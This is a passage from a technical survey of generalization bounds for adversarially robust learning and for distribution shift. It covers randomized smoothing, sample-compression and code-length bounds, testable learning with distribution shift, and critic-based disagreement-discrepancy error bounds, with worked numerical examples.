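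For neural networks, Mustafa and colleagues replaced the worst-case loss with a larger quantity that sampling can bound. They use randomized smoothing, a method by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues that turns any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If one label wins by a large enough majority, no small alteration of the input can change the result. For noise of standard deviation σ and alterations of length up to ρ, it is enough that the winning label's probability p satisfies

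Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ ρ/σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function (unrelated to the Φ in the spectral bound). With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, the label must win at least 69.1 percent of the time. With ρ = 0.5, it must win 84.1 percent of the time.

Their substitute loss is 0 if the smoothed classifier is correct and passes this test, and 1 otherwise. It counts some robust predictions as errors, for example a correct label that is predicted 65 percent of the time when the test requires 69.1 percent. But it is never smaller than the worst-case loss, so a PAC-Bayes bound on the substitute also bounds the adversarial risk. Because p and the average over the posterior are estimated by sampling, Mustafa and colleagues use a lower confidence limit for p and widen the final bound to allow for the remaining error. With ten networks, 50,000 images and 1,000 noisy copies of each image,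 the procedure requires 500 million predictions.

Mustafa and colleagues report the first non-vacuous bounds on the adversarial risk of neural networks, for convolutional networks with random weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The complexity term depends on how far training moved the weights relative to the noise in them, and contains no product of spectral norms. They also prove that, for a linear classifier, adding noise to the weights can raise the average worst-case loss, because it tends to lengthen the weight vector, and a longer vector amplifies input perturbations more. Smoothing the inputs counteracts this by limiting how quickly the classifier's confidence can change with the input, whatever its weights are.

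The certificate covers a network drawn at random from the posterior and used with smoothing, so every prediction requires many noisy evaluations. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies the smoothed majority vote, which combines the networks rather than relying on a single random draw. Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee also applies only to alterations of limited Euclidean length. If an adversary changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the alteration has length 1.74, about seven times the 0.25 in the example. To certify a prediction against an alteration of that length with σ still at 0.5, the network would have to predict the correct label in more than 99.9 percent of noisy evaluations.

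## Compression bounds on error under worst-case perturbation

Compression bounds apply to a single fixed model, whereas the non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds on a neural network's adversarial risk apply to networks with random weights. The spectral bounds also apply to a single fixed network, but their values are far above 1. The penalty in a compression bound depends on the length of the model's description, which either lists the few training examples the model depends on or encodes its weights as a short string of bits.

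### Why a model built from a few examples generalizes

Suppose a fixed procedure turns any k examples into a model, and for some k of the m training examples, the resulting model correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of all m. As in ordinary sample compression, if those k examples had been chosen in advance, the other m − k would be a test set. A model with adversarial risk above ε misclassifies some allowed perturbation of each test example with probability above ε, so it would pass the whole test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k).

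To allow for a choice made after seeing the data, the bound has to cover all possible choices, and there are at most m^k ordered lists of k examples. Requiring m^k · (1 − ε)^(m−k) to be at most δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_adv(h) ≤ ( k ln m + ln(1/δ) ) / (m − k).

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth used this argument for ordinary risk in 1986. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) notes that it remains valid for the worst-case loss. If the model fails on some of the remaining examples, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the pass-or-fail test, and the bound becomes the worst-case error rate on all the remaining examples plus √((k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (2(m − k))).

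The table gives values for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Examples the model depends on | Bound if no alteration of a training example causes an error | Penalty added to the worst-case error rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 9.6 points |
| 300 | 5.5% | 16.6 points |
| 1,000 | 18.7% | 30.5 points |

### Finding a small set of examples

These bounds are useful only if small enough sets of examples exist. Montasser and colleagues proved that such sets exist for every class H with a finite VC dimension V (the largest number of inputs its models can label in every possible way), whatever the perturbation sets are. The result also involves the dual VC dimension V*, the size of the largest set of models for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For example, straight lines can separate three points in a plane in every possible way but not four, so linear classifiers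 in the plane have V = 3. Two lines can cut the plane into four regions, one for each combination of two answers. Three lines make at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three answers, so V* = 2.

Assume that some model in H has an adversarial risk of zero. The construction has five steps.

1. Choose a number n proportional to V. For every group of n training examples, find a model in H that correctly classifies all allowed alterations of those n. This gives a finite pool of models.
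2. Expand the training set by adding every allowed alteration of every training input, with the original's label. The expanded set may be infinite.
3. Compare the altered inputs by which models in the pool get them right. If two inputs have the same pattern of right and wrong answers, keep only one of them. Because V* is finite, the number of patterns grows only polynomially with the size of the pool, so the remaining list is finite.
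4. Run a boosting algorithm on this list. In each round, it picks a model from the pool whose weighted error on the list is below one third, then increases the weight of the inputs that model got wrong. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. At the end, at least 5/9 of the chosen models are right on each listed input.
5. Thin the vote. A random sample of the chosen models, with a size proportional to V*, can keep the share of correct votes within 1/18 of its original value on every input at once. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right everywhere on the list.

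Step 4 works because the pool always contains a model with weighted error below one third. Ordinary learning theory guarantees that, for any weighting of the list, there are n listed inputs such that every model in H that gets all of them right has a weighted error this low. Each of these inputs is an alteration of some training example. The pool contains a model trained on those original examples that is right on all their alterations, including the n listed inputs.

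The final vote is correct on every alteration of every training example. It can be rebuilt from the groups of n examples used to build its members, so the number of examples needed, k, is proportional to V · V* and does not grow with the sample size. For instance, 15 models built from 20 examples each give k = 300, for which the bound in the table is 5.5 percent.

To reach an adversarial risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, a sample size of the following order is sufficient:

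(V·V*/ε) · log(V·V*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ).

The size of the perturbation sets does not appear in this formula. However, the dual dimension V* can make the bound large, because its only general limit is V* < 2^(V+1). With V = 10, the product V · V* is 100 if the two dimensions are equal but could be as high as 20,470 under this limit. For linear classifiers, V* is at most proportional to V.

If no model in H is perfectly robust, Montasser and colleagues first find the largest part of the training set that some model in H classifies robustly, and then boost on that part. The required sample size then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants in this version are large. For 60,000 examples, the proof allows for 529 rounds of boosting. Even if each round's model needed only 10 examples, k would be about 5,290 and the penalty would be 73 percentage points.

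### What the construction asks of a practitioner

Step 1 requires an exact robust learner, which finds a model that is right on every alteration of the chosen examples whenever H contains one. Adversarial training does not guarantee this for neural networks, and even checking whether a network is right on every alteration is NP-hard. Step 3 requires a complete list of the ways alterations can split the pool into right and wrong models. An attack algorithm finds some of these splits but cannot verify that it has found them all.

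Even with both tools, the number of calls to the robust learner is of order m^V, and the time and memory for boosting are of order m^(V·V*). For linear classifiers in the plane with 60,000 examples, that is about 2 × 10^14 calls and 5 × 10^28 operations. The proof also assumes more than 2V examples. A network that can fit every possible labelling of its 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the proof does not cover it at that sample size. Montasser and colleagues concede that their method might not be practical and present it as a reason to study ensembles for robust learning.

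### Why the learner may have to leave the class

The final vote usually does not belong to H. For example, a vote of several linear classifiers can have a boundary with corners. A learning method is proper if it always outputs a member of H, and improper otherwise. Choosing the model in H with the lowest worst-case training error is a proper method, and adversarial training approximates it. In ordinary classification, proper learning is sufficient for every class with a finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues proved that it is not always sufficient for adversarial risk, even when V = 1 and the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius.

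In the counterexample, 300 inputs all have the label +1, and their perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, H contains one model that outputs −1 at one altered point in each chosen input's perturbation set and +1 everywhere else. No two models output −1 at the same point, so the VC dimension of H is 1. Every model is correct on all 300 unaltered inputs, so ordinary test data cannot distinguish between them.

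Now suppose the data come from only 200 of the inputs, and the learner sees 100 examples. One model in H has all its flaws near the 100 inputs that never occur, so its adversarial risk is zero, but the learner cannot identify it. At best, the learner can choose a model with no flaws near the examples it has seen, which puts all 100 flaws near the other 200 inputs. Only half of those inputs can occur, and the learner cannot tell which. On average, 50 flaws are near inputs that can occur, so the adversarial risk is about 50/200, or 25 percent.

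An improper method can succeed here by taking a majority vote of any three models, which is right everywhere because no two models share a flaw. Montasser and colleagues combined classes of this type for all sample sizes into a single class on which proper methods fail at every sample size. The combined class still has a VC dimension of 1.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) argues more generally for going beyond minimising training error. It is less clear how far the counterexample applies to real networks, because its flaws are isolated points arranged to make the learner fail. The 2019 paper leaves open whether any neural network class of practical interest has such a gap.

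### When a member of the class is enough

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives a condition under which proper learning works. A model's margin area is the set of inputs for which some allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction. The adversarial risk is the probability that an input is misclassified or lies in the margin area. If H and the class of its models' margin areas both have finite VC dimension, choosing the model in H with the lowest worst-case training error is sufficient. The required sample size is of order (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε², where D is the sum of the two VC dimensions.

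The margin areas in the counterexample are too varied for this, because they can pick out the 300 inputs in a huge number of combinations. Ashtiani and colleagues believe most natural classes satisfy the condition, and give linear classifiers with norm balls as an example. For such classes, the case for ensembles is weaker than the 2019 lower bound suggests.

Unlabelled data can also help, because checking whether an input lies in a model's margin area requires no label. If some model in H has zero adversarial risk and the learner knows the exact probability of every model's margin area, it can discard all models whose margin area has positive probability. It then needs about as many labelled examples as in ordinary learning.

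When no model is perfectly robust, a learner may need to know more than each model's error rate and the probability of its margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues give an example with two models for which all four of these probabilities are 1/3. The first model's misclassified inputs are exactly those in its margin area, so its adversarial risk is 1/3. Only half of the second model's misclassified inputs are in its margin area, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. A second distribution reverses the models' roles without changing the four probabilities, so a learner that knows only these probabilities cannot tell which model is more robust.

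### Using an attacker instead of a list of alterations

A perfect attacker could replace the complete list in step 3. Ashtiani and colleagues consider an attacker that makes a fixed number of queries per input and finds an alteration that fools the model whenever one exists. They add the queried points to the training set and compress this larger set with an ordinary compression scheme. They record each altered point by storing the original example and the position of the query in the attacker's sequence, which takes only a few bits. If the ordinary scheme always outputs a member of H, the required sample size is of order t log² t, with t = V/ε², and no longer depends on the dual dimension.

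They also draw the converse conclusion. If a class with such a scheme needs far more data for robust learning than for ordinary learning, no attacker of this kind exists for it, so the alterations that fool its models must be hard to find. This may somewhat reassure a defender, but it does not certify robustness.

PGD and AutoAttack are imperfect attackers, and a perfect one may not exist even for simple models. For linear classifiers in the plane, if the perturbation set is a diamond around the input, an alteration can change the answer only if moving to one of the four corners does, so querying the input and the corners is enough. If the set is a disc, no fixed number of queries is enough for every linear classifier, because the boundary can cut off a sliver of the disc between two queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the test may also count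 errors just outside the disc. For a disc of radius 1 and a tolerance γ, the number of queries per input is of order 1/√γ, so a tolerance 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many queries. But they also describe a class with a VC dimension of 1 for which even this tolerance does not help.

### Learners that use the whole perturbation set

A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. Suppose an input has infinitely many features and an adversary can change all but ten of them at will. Linear classifiers on all the features have an infinite VC dimension, but a learner can ignore the corruptible features and fit a classifier to the other ten. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) use an example of this type in *Adversarially Robust Learning* to show that the 2019 bound can be infinitely far from the number of samples needed.

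They also found that the 2019 algorithm can fail on learnable problems. Like adversarial training, it is a local learner, meaning that it is given the allowed alterations of the training examples but not those of other inputs. In their counterexample, inputs come in pairs, one positive and one negative, with a third point between them. All models in H agree on the labels of each pair, but H contains a model for every labelling of the middle points. For each pair, the middle point is an allowed alteration of either the positive or the negative input, with equal probability.

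A local learner has to guess the label of the middle point for every pair outside its sample. For any sample size, we can use enough pairs that its expected adversarial risk is at least 1/6 for some assignment of the middle points. A learner with access to the whole perturbation set needs no training examples, because it can look up which member of each pair the adversary can turn into the middle point. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the example does not contradict the 2019 theorem.

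The 2022 paper also constructs a nearly optimal learner. It considers every data set of n examples that some model in H can classify robustly, and connects two data sets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and a common allowed alteration. A learner given the n − 1 shared examples and asked to label the common alteration receives the same information in both cases, so any answer is wrong for one of the two data sets. The algorithm chooses the label for every such pair in advance to spread the errors as evenly as possible over the data sets. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected adversarial risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

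The same graph of conflicts yields a new dimension, which is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable. If some model in H is perfectly robust, the required sample size is proportional to this dimension divided by ε, apart from logarithmic factors. But the graph contains every possible data set of a given size, so no one can build it for images in practice. The learner also has to know the perturbation set of every possible input, which is a stronger requirement than being able to alter the training examples.

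Randomized smoothing, which also averages over alterations of the input at prediction time, is a practical method that is not local in this sense.

### A learnable class with no bounded compression scheme

Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved that in ordinary two-class learning, every learnable class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on its VC dimension V, not on the number of examples. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) proves that this does not extend to robust learning, by constructing a robustly learnable class with no robust compression scheme of bounded size. Such schemes therefore cannot explain every case in which robust learning succeeds.

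Attias and colleagues constructed a class that is robustly learnable but has no robust compression scheme of bounded size. They started from a class of partial models, which leave the label undefined on some inputs. Noga Alon and colleagues had shown that one such class has a VC dimension of 1 but no compression scheme of bounded size. Attias and colleagues gave every input a twin and let the adversary swap the two. Each new model gives both twins the partial model's label if it has one, and otherwise gives them opposite labels, so that the adversary can always cause an error. The new models can therefore be robust only where the old ones were defined, so a robust compression scheme of bounded size for the new class would also give one for the old class, which has none. The new class is still learnable because its graph of conflicts has no cycles. A learner can therefore resolve the conflicts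 so that each data set loses at most one, which keeps the expected error at about 1/n for n training examples.

The result shows that robust learnability is not equivalent to compression to a fixed number of examples. It does not contradict the 2019 theorem, because the new class has infinite VC dimension. It also does not rule out compression sets that grow slowly with the sample. If k grew like ln m, the bound would still approach zero, since (ln m)²/m does. Attias and colleagues cite a general result that a problem is learnable exactly when one can compress its samples to a vanishing fraction of their size.

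They also proved positive results for finite perturbation sets. Suppose a class has an ordinary compression scheme that keeps 10 examples. When applied to the expanded training set, the scheme may keep altered inputs, and it must then also record which alteration produced each one. If an adversary may shift each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps in either direction, each value has 17 options, and recording one alteration takes about 12,600 bits. For 10 alterations and 50,000 training images, the bound on the error rate is about 1.7, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

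The robust scheme need not be larger than the ordinary one if the ordinary scheme is stable, meaning that removing an example it did not keep never changes the result. The support vector machine is an example. Storing only the 10 original images is then enough, because generating their alterations again and rerunning the scheme gives the same model. The bound is then about 0.2 percent, if the class contains a model that is right on every alteration of the training images. Attias and colleagues leave open whether a robust scheme of similar size exists without stability. Their reductions also mean that progress on ordinary compression would carry over to robust compression. For example, a proof of the long-standing conjecture that every class has a scheme of size proportional to V would also give robust schemes, with an extra factor for recording the alterations.

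### Code length with a worst-case loss

Code-length bounds avoid the pool of models, the boosting and the VC dimension. One can train a network in any way, compress its weights and count the bits. The Occam bound also holds for the worst-case loss, so with a code of L(h) bits and n examples,

R_adv(h) ≤ R̂_adv(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A network with 100,000 weights, of which only 1,000 are non-zero, can be described in about 16,000 bits. About 8,000 bits record which weights are non-zero, and another 8,000 store their values at 8 bits each. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is √(11,093/120,000), or about 0.30. If the worst-case training error is 10 percent, the adversarial risk is at most about 40 percent.

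The two forms of compression have similar penalties. Naming one of 60,000 examples takes about 16 bits, so a list of 1,000 examples takes about 16,000 bits, and a code of that length also has a penalty of about 0.30. Halving the penalty would require a code about a quarter as long. If the network is right on every alteration of every training example, the bound improves to 11,093/60,000, or 18.5 percent. The adversary does not change the penalty, so the size limits from the ordinary bound still apply.

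The bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. Rounding weights or setting them to zero moves the decision boundary slightly. An input that narrowly withstood every allowed perturbation may then become vulnerable, even if the network still classifies the unaltered input correctly. One therefore has to measure the worst-case training error again after compression.

As with the PAC-Bayes bounds, a valid certificate requires an upper bound on that error, which formal verification may provide if the compressed network is small enough. One could also combine the code-length bound with the surrogate loss that Mustafa and colleagues used for randomized smoothing. The resulting bound would cover a single network with fixed weights instead of a random one, but only for the smoothed version of that network and only for perturbations of bounded Euclidean norm.

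## Testing the deployment data before certifying a model

A more cautious approach assumes very little about the target inputs, rather than relying on a distance between domains or a fixed perturbation set. Its algorithms test a sample of unlabelled target data and certify the model only if the data pass, so the approach cannot be used before deployment data exist.

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) present the approach as a way to avoid computing the distances of Ben-David and Mansour, which takes exponential time with every known algorithm, even for linear classifiers. An algorithm that may abstain only has to identify some of the cases in which its model is safe, so it does not have to compute the distance.

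### Soundness and completeness

In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a model h. If some model in the class H labels both domains perfectly, so that λ = 0, the algorithm must satisfy two conditions for the chosen ε and δ:

- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, the target risk of h is at most ε.
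- **Completeness:** if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An algorithm that always rejects is sound, because it never issues a false certificate. Completeness rules out such an algorithm, but it requires acceptance only when the input distribution has not changed. A TDS algorithm may therefore reject a harmless shift, such as a new camera stamping a serial number in the corner of every image.

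The probability in the soundness condition is taken over the whole procedure, not just the cases where the algorithm accepts. If δ = 0.05 and an algorithm accepts only 4 percent of the samples from some target, all of those acceptances could be wrong without violating the condition.

If λ is above zero, the bound on the target risk is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no TDS algorithm can avoid a term proportional to λ. Testing therefore removes the distance term from the bound, but the bound still depends on the assumption about labels.

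### An algorithm for linear classifiers

The classifiers here are linear, with two classes and a boundary through the origin. Each has a unit vector v and labels an input x with the sign of v·x. The source inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. The theorem also covers other isotropic log-concave distributions, which have the same mean and variance and a density whose logarithm is concave. The algorithm has five steps.

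1. Train a classifier v̂ on part of the source data.
2. Measure its error on the rest of the source data.
3. Convert this error into an angle. Two classifiers disagree on a share of Gaussian inputs equal to the angle between their vectors divided by π. If v̂ errs on 0.64 percent of source inputs and the true classifier v* makes no errors, the angle between them is 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees.
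4. Test whether any vector within roughly this angle of v̂ could disagree with v̂ on many target inputs. If so, reject.
5. Otherwise, accept and output v̂.

The source labels confine v* to a narrow cone around v̂. If every classifier in the cone agrees with v̂ on nearly all target inputs, then v* does too, so v̂ is right on nearly all of them. But v̂ does badly on a target that puts most of its inputs in the thin wedge between the boundaries of v̂ and v*. It misclassifies every input in this wedge, which contains less than 1 percent of source inputs.

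### Why a few moments can be enough

Checking every vector in the cone separately is impossible, so Klivans and colleagues use an earlier test that requires only low-degree moments. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, and its degree is the number of coordinates in the product.

Suppose v̂ and a vector at angle θ disagree on x. Then x must be close to the boundary of v̂ relative to how far it extends sideways:

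|v̂·x| ≤ tan θ · |w·x|

for some unit vector w perpendicular to v̂. Now cut the space into strips parallel to the boundary, each of width θ. An input between iθ and (i+1)θ from the boundary must extend about i units sideways for the two classifiers to disagree on it. If the average squared sideways extent in that strip is 1, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such inputs to 1/i². This average is a second moment, and a single matrix of second moments covers all sideways directions at once. It is therefore enough to count the target inputs in each strip and calculate one matrix per strip.

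With θ = 0.02, each pair of strips on either side of the boundary contains at most 1.6 percent of Gaussian inputs. If the target sample also satisfies this limit and has unit variance parallel to the boundary, the disagreement is at most 1.6 · (1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 4.2 percent. Apart from sampling error, the target risk of v̂ is then at most 4.2 percent, however else the target differs. This bound is about seven times the actual figure for Gaussian inputs, 0.64 percent, because it uses only second moments.

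The theorem requires a target sample of order d⁴/(ε²δ) for d features. With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 200 billion inputs, times an unspecified constant. For λ = 0, Klivans and colleagues also give a test that needs a smaller sample. It counts the target inputs in the disagreement region, where classifiers that are nearly perfect on the source give different labels. With the same settings, this test requires about 5,800 target inputs, again times a constant.

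The test that needs fewer resources fails if the boundary may lie far from the origin. Suppose there are 100 features and the true boundary is at distance 10 in an unknown direction. Nearly all source inputs then have the same label, so a learner cannot infer the direction from them. Any input longer than 10 falls in the disagreement region. About half of all source inputs are that long, so the test would reject even the source distribution.

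When the classifier's linear boundary is far from the origin, the algorithm predicts the majority label everywhere and uses moments to check that few target inputs lie beyond the boundary. For a standard Gaussian, the average of (v·x)⁴ is 3 for every unit vector v. If the target matches the Gaussian's moments of degree 4, Markov's inequality implies that at most 3/4⁴, or 1.2 percent, of its inputs lie beyond a boundary at distance 4, whatever the boundary's direction. Matching moments of degree 8 lowers this bound to 0.16 percent. But with 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree up to 4 and 352 billion of degree up to 8.

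For richer classes, Klivans and colleagues use sandwiching polynomials, two polynomials of degree k that bound the model's output from below and above, with a small average squared gap between them on the source. The squared gap is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If the target matches the source on those moments, the average squared gap is about as small on the target. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts with its sign.

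This version guarantees a target risk of at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error. If λ is 1 percent, the limit is 32 percent plus ε, and once λ exceeds 1.6 percent, the limit is worse than random guessing between two equally common classes.

| Model class | Source inputs | Condition on λ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | isotropic log-concave | none | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
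| Linear, any boundary | Gaussian | λ = 0 | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Linear, any boundary | Gaussian or uniform bits | none | about d^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | uniform bits | none | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Testing can also be much harder than learning. A function of d bits is monotone if switching a bit on never changes its output from positive to negative. Ordinary learning of monotone functions takes time roughly exponential in √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS algorithm for them needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when d is large. For d = 1,000, this is about a trillion examples.

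### Networks that predict numbers

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to regression, where a network predicts a number and the loss is the root mean squared error. When the algorithm accepts, the target loss is at most the lowest source loss in the class, plus λ, plus ε. Here λ now stands for the smallest sum of source and target losses, and no large constant multiplies it.

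The algorithm uses a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and stored examples. It builds features from source and target examples together, then uses fresh samples to compare the average products of these features in the two domains. If the averages nearly match, two functions of the features that are close on the source are also close on the target. The algorithm outputs a function of these features, so it cannot certify an already-trained network.

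The source inputs must either lie in a ball of fixed radius and be hypercontractive, or have a distribution whose tails fall faster than exponentially. Hypercontractivity limits the high moments of polynomials in terms of their low moments and ensures that the test accepts unshifted data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow any distribution of target inputs, but they assume that the target labels are bounded, or at least have a bounded moment of degree above 2, and prove that some such limit is necessary. For example, if one target input in a million has a label of one million and the model predicts zero there, that input alone raises the loss to 1,000, and an unlabelled sample would not reveal the problem.

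For bounded inputs, the running times match the best known times for learning without shift. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the time is polynomial in the number of features, the bound on the labels and 1/ε. For a single ReLU unit, it includes a factor of 2^O(1/ε). Ignoring the hidden constant, this factor is about 1,000 at ε = 0.1 and 10³⁰ at ε = 0.01. For general networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer, the exponent is of order k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε. With 100 units, depth 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 20,000, so the method is far from practical for deployed networks.

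### Abstaining on individual inputs

A TDS algorithm accepts or rejects the target sample as a whole. If 5 percent of a hospital's images come from a new scanner, it may reject the entire sample, even if the model would work well on the other 95 percent. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead allows the model to abstain on individual inputs. An adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model may choose the target inputs, which need not resemble the source inputs. If the true labelling belongs to a class with finite VC dimension, the model is guaranteed to make few errors on the target and to abstain rarely on source inputs. No such guarantee existed before, even for intervals on a line.

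Montasser argues that a guarantee for arbitrary target inputs requires both abstention and access to the target inputs during training. Suppose inputs are numbers, those labelled positive form an unknown interval, and all 1,000 source examples are labelled negative. A small positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. A rule that was fixed before seeing the target inputs and abstained whenever the label was uncertain would abstain almost everywhere. If the target inputs are spread out like the source inputs, no gap can contain many of them, so predicting "negative" everywhere is safe. If 300 target inputs fall in one gap, the model can abstain there and will rarely abstain on source inputs.

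To find such inputs, one can search for a model that fits the source data but disagrees with h on many target inputs, and abstain wherever the two disagree. A routine that minimises training error can do this search if one labels the target inputs with the opposite of h's predictions. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm is efficient if the model class has an efficient routine of this kind, but for many classes none is known.

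The limit on abstentions applies only to source inputs, and the abstention rate on the target can be higher by up to the total variation distance. In the earlier camera example, a model that abstains at night abstains on 1 percent of source images and 50 percent of the customer's images. It still errs on 1 percent of day images, or 0.5 percent of all the customer's images. If the domains have no inputs in common, the model may abstain on every target input. The error rate is a share of all target inputs, including those on which the model abstains. If the model errs on 1 percent of inputs and abstains on 90 percent, one in ten of its answers is wrong.

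Theorists call this framework PQ learning, after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. A PQ algorithm can also serve as a TDS algorithm by rejecting the whole sample if it abstains too often. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves the converse for algorithms that must work with any source distribution. Its construction uses the TDS algorithm's rejections as weak evidence of where the two distributions differ, and combines many rejections to make decisions about single inputs. Earlier work had found PQ learning computationally intractable for linear classifiers, so TDS learning is also intractable for them without some assumption about the source, such as the Gaussian assumption in the table.

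*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that sandwiching polynomials with a small average absolute gap are enough for both PQ learning and tolerant TDS learning, in which the algorithm must also accept moderate shifts. This is a weaker requirement than a small squared gap. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different standard, based on multiaccuracy, for the error of an accepted model. Multiaccuracy requires a predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with every function in a chosen class. Meeting the new standard is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels, so the known lower bounds for that problem apply.

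### Training a critic to disagree

For large networks that are already trained, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search for a rival model. They train a critic h′ to agree with the deployed model h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′).

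If h′ is replaced by the true labelling y*, the two disagreement rates are the target risk and the source risk. So R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. Nobody can calculate Δ(h, y*) without target labels, but if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, one can use that instead. With n_S source and n_T target examples held out from training the critic, the bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

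Suppose h has a source error of 5 percent, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of source inputs and 30 percent of target inputs. The discrepancy is 27 points. With 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the bound on target error is 5 + 27 + 3.4 = 35.4 percent.

The word "almost" in the title refers to the assumption that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′) for the critic that training finds. If the true labelling in this example had a discrepancy of 40 points, the target error would be 45 percent and the bound would be wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so the theorem's value depends on how plausible the assumption is.

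Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption on the grounds that the critic is trained to make h look bad, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. The critic is a linear function of the network's internal features or of its logits, the scores it gives to each class. Earlier experiments suggest that linear functions of such features can be accurate even under large shifts. If h would not fail on the target under any simple labelling that fits the source data, Rosenfeld and Garg consider it more likely that h works than that the true labelling is very complex.

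Zhang and colleagues also fix h and search for a rival classifier when they compute their disparity discrepancy, but their bound adds λ and a term for the complexity of the hypothesis class. Rosenfeld and Garg replace both terms with their assumption about the critic, which makes their bound small enough to be useful.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical images. The shifts included new hospitals, later years, different artistic styles and artificial corruptions. For δ = 0.01, the table shows the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted. Average thresholded confidence is an earlier method designed to estimate accuracy from the network's confidence, not to give an upper bound on error.

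| Method | Gap, ordinary training | Valid, ordinary training | Gap, domain-adversarial training | Valid, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points | 18.3% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 9.4 points | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 6.4 points | 41.7% |

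With ordinary training, the bound computed from logits was valid in 98.9 percent of cases and off by 15 points on average. Some of this looseness comes from small samples. A few targets had only 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is about 19 points, even with 10,000 source examples. Restricting critics to fewer features tightened the bounds, but with too few features the bounds became invalid.

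Domain-adversarial training caused most of the failures, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. A critic with discrepancy Δ can tell the domains apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 by guessing "target" wherever it disagrees with h. The critic with a 27-point discrepancy would be right 63.5 percent of the time. Domain-adversarial training removes the information needed to do this, so there may be no critic on the resulting features or logits with a large discrepancy, even if h errs often. One can avoid this failure by checking how the network was trained. Other failures may give no warning, and success on benchmarks does not guarantee that the assumption will hold for a new shift.

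### Discounting inputs that both domains share

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried to tighten the bound where the domains overlap. There, the critic's training goals conflict, because it should agree with h on source inputs and disagree on nearly identical target inputs. In their synthetic experiments, critics trained this way disagreed with h more than necessary. Their overlap-aware method trains a domain classifier and weights each target input's disagreement loss by the probability that the input comes from the target. Target inputs that look like source data then add little to the loss.

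This also assumes that errors of h in the overlap region contribute no more to the target risk than to the source risk. The camera example violates this assumption if the overlap region includes night images, which are far more common in the target than in the source.

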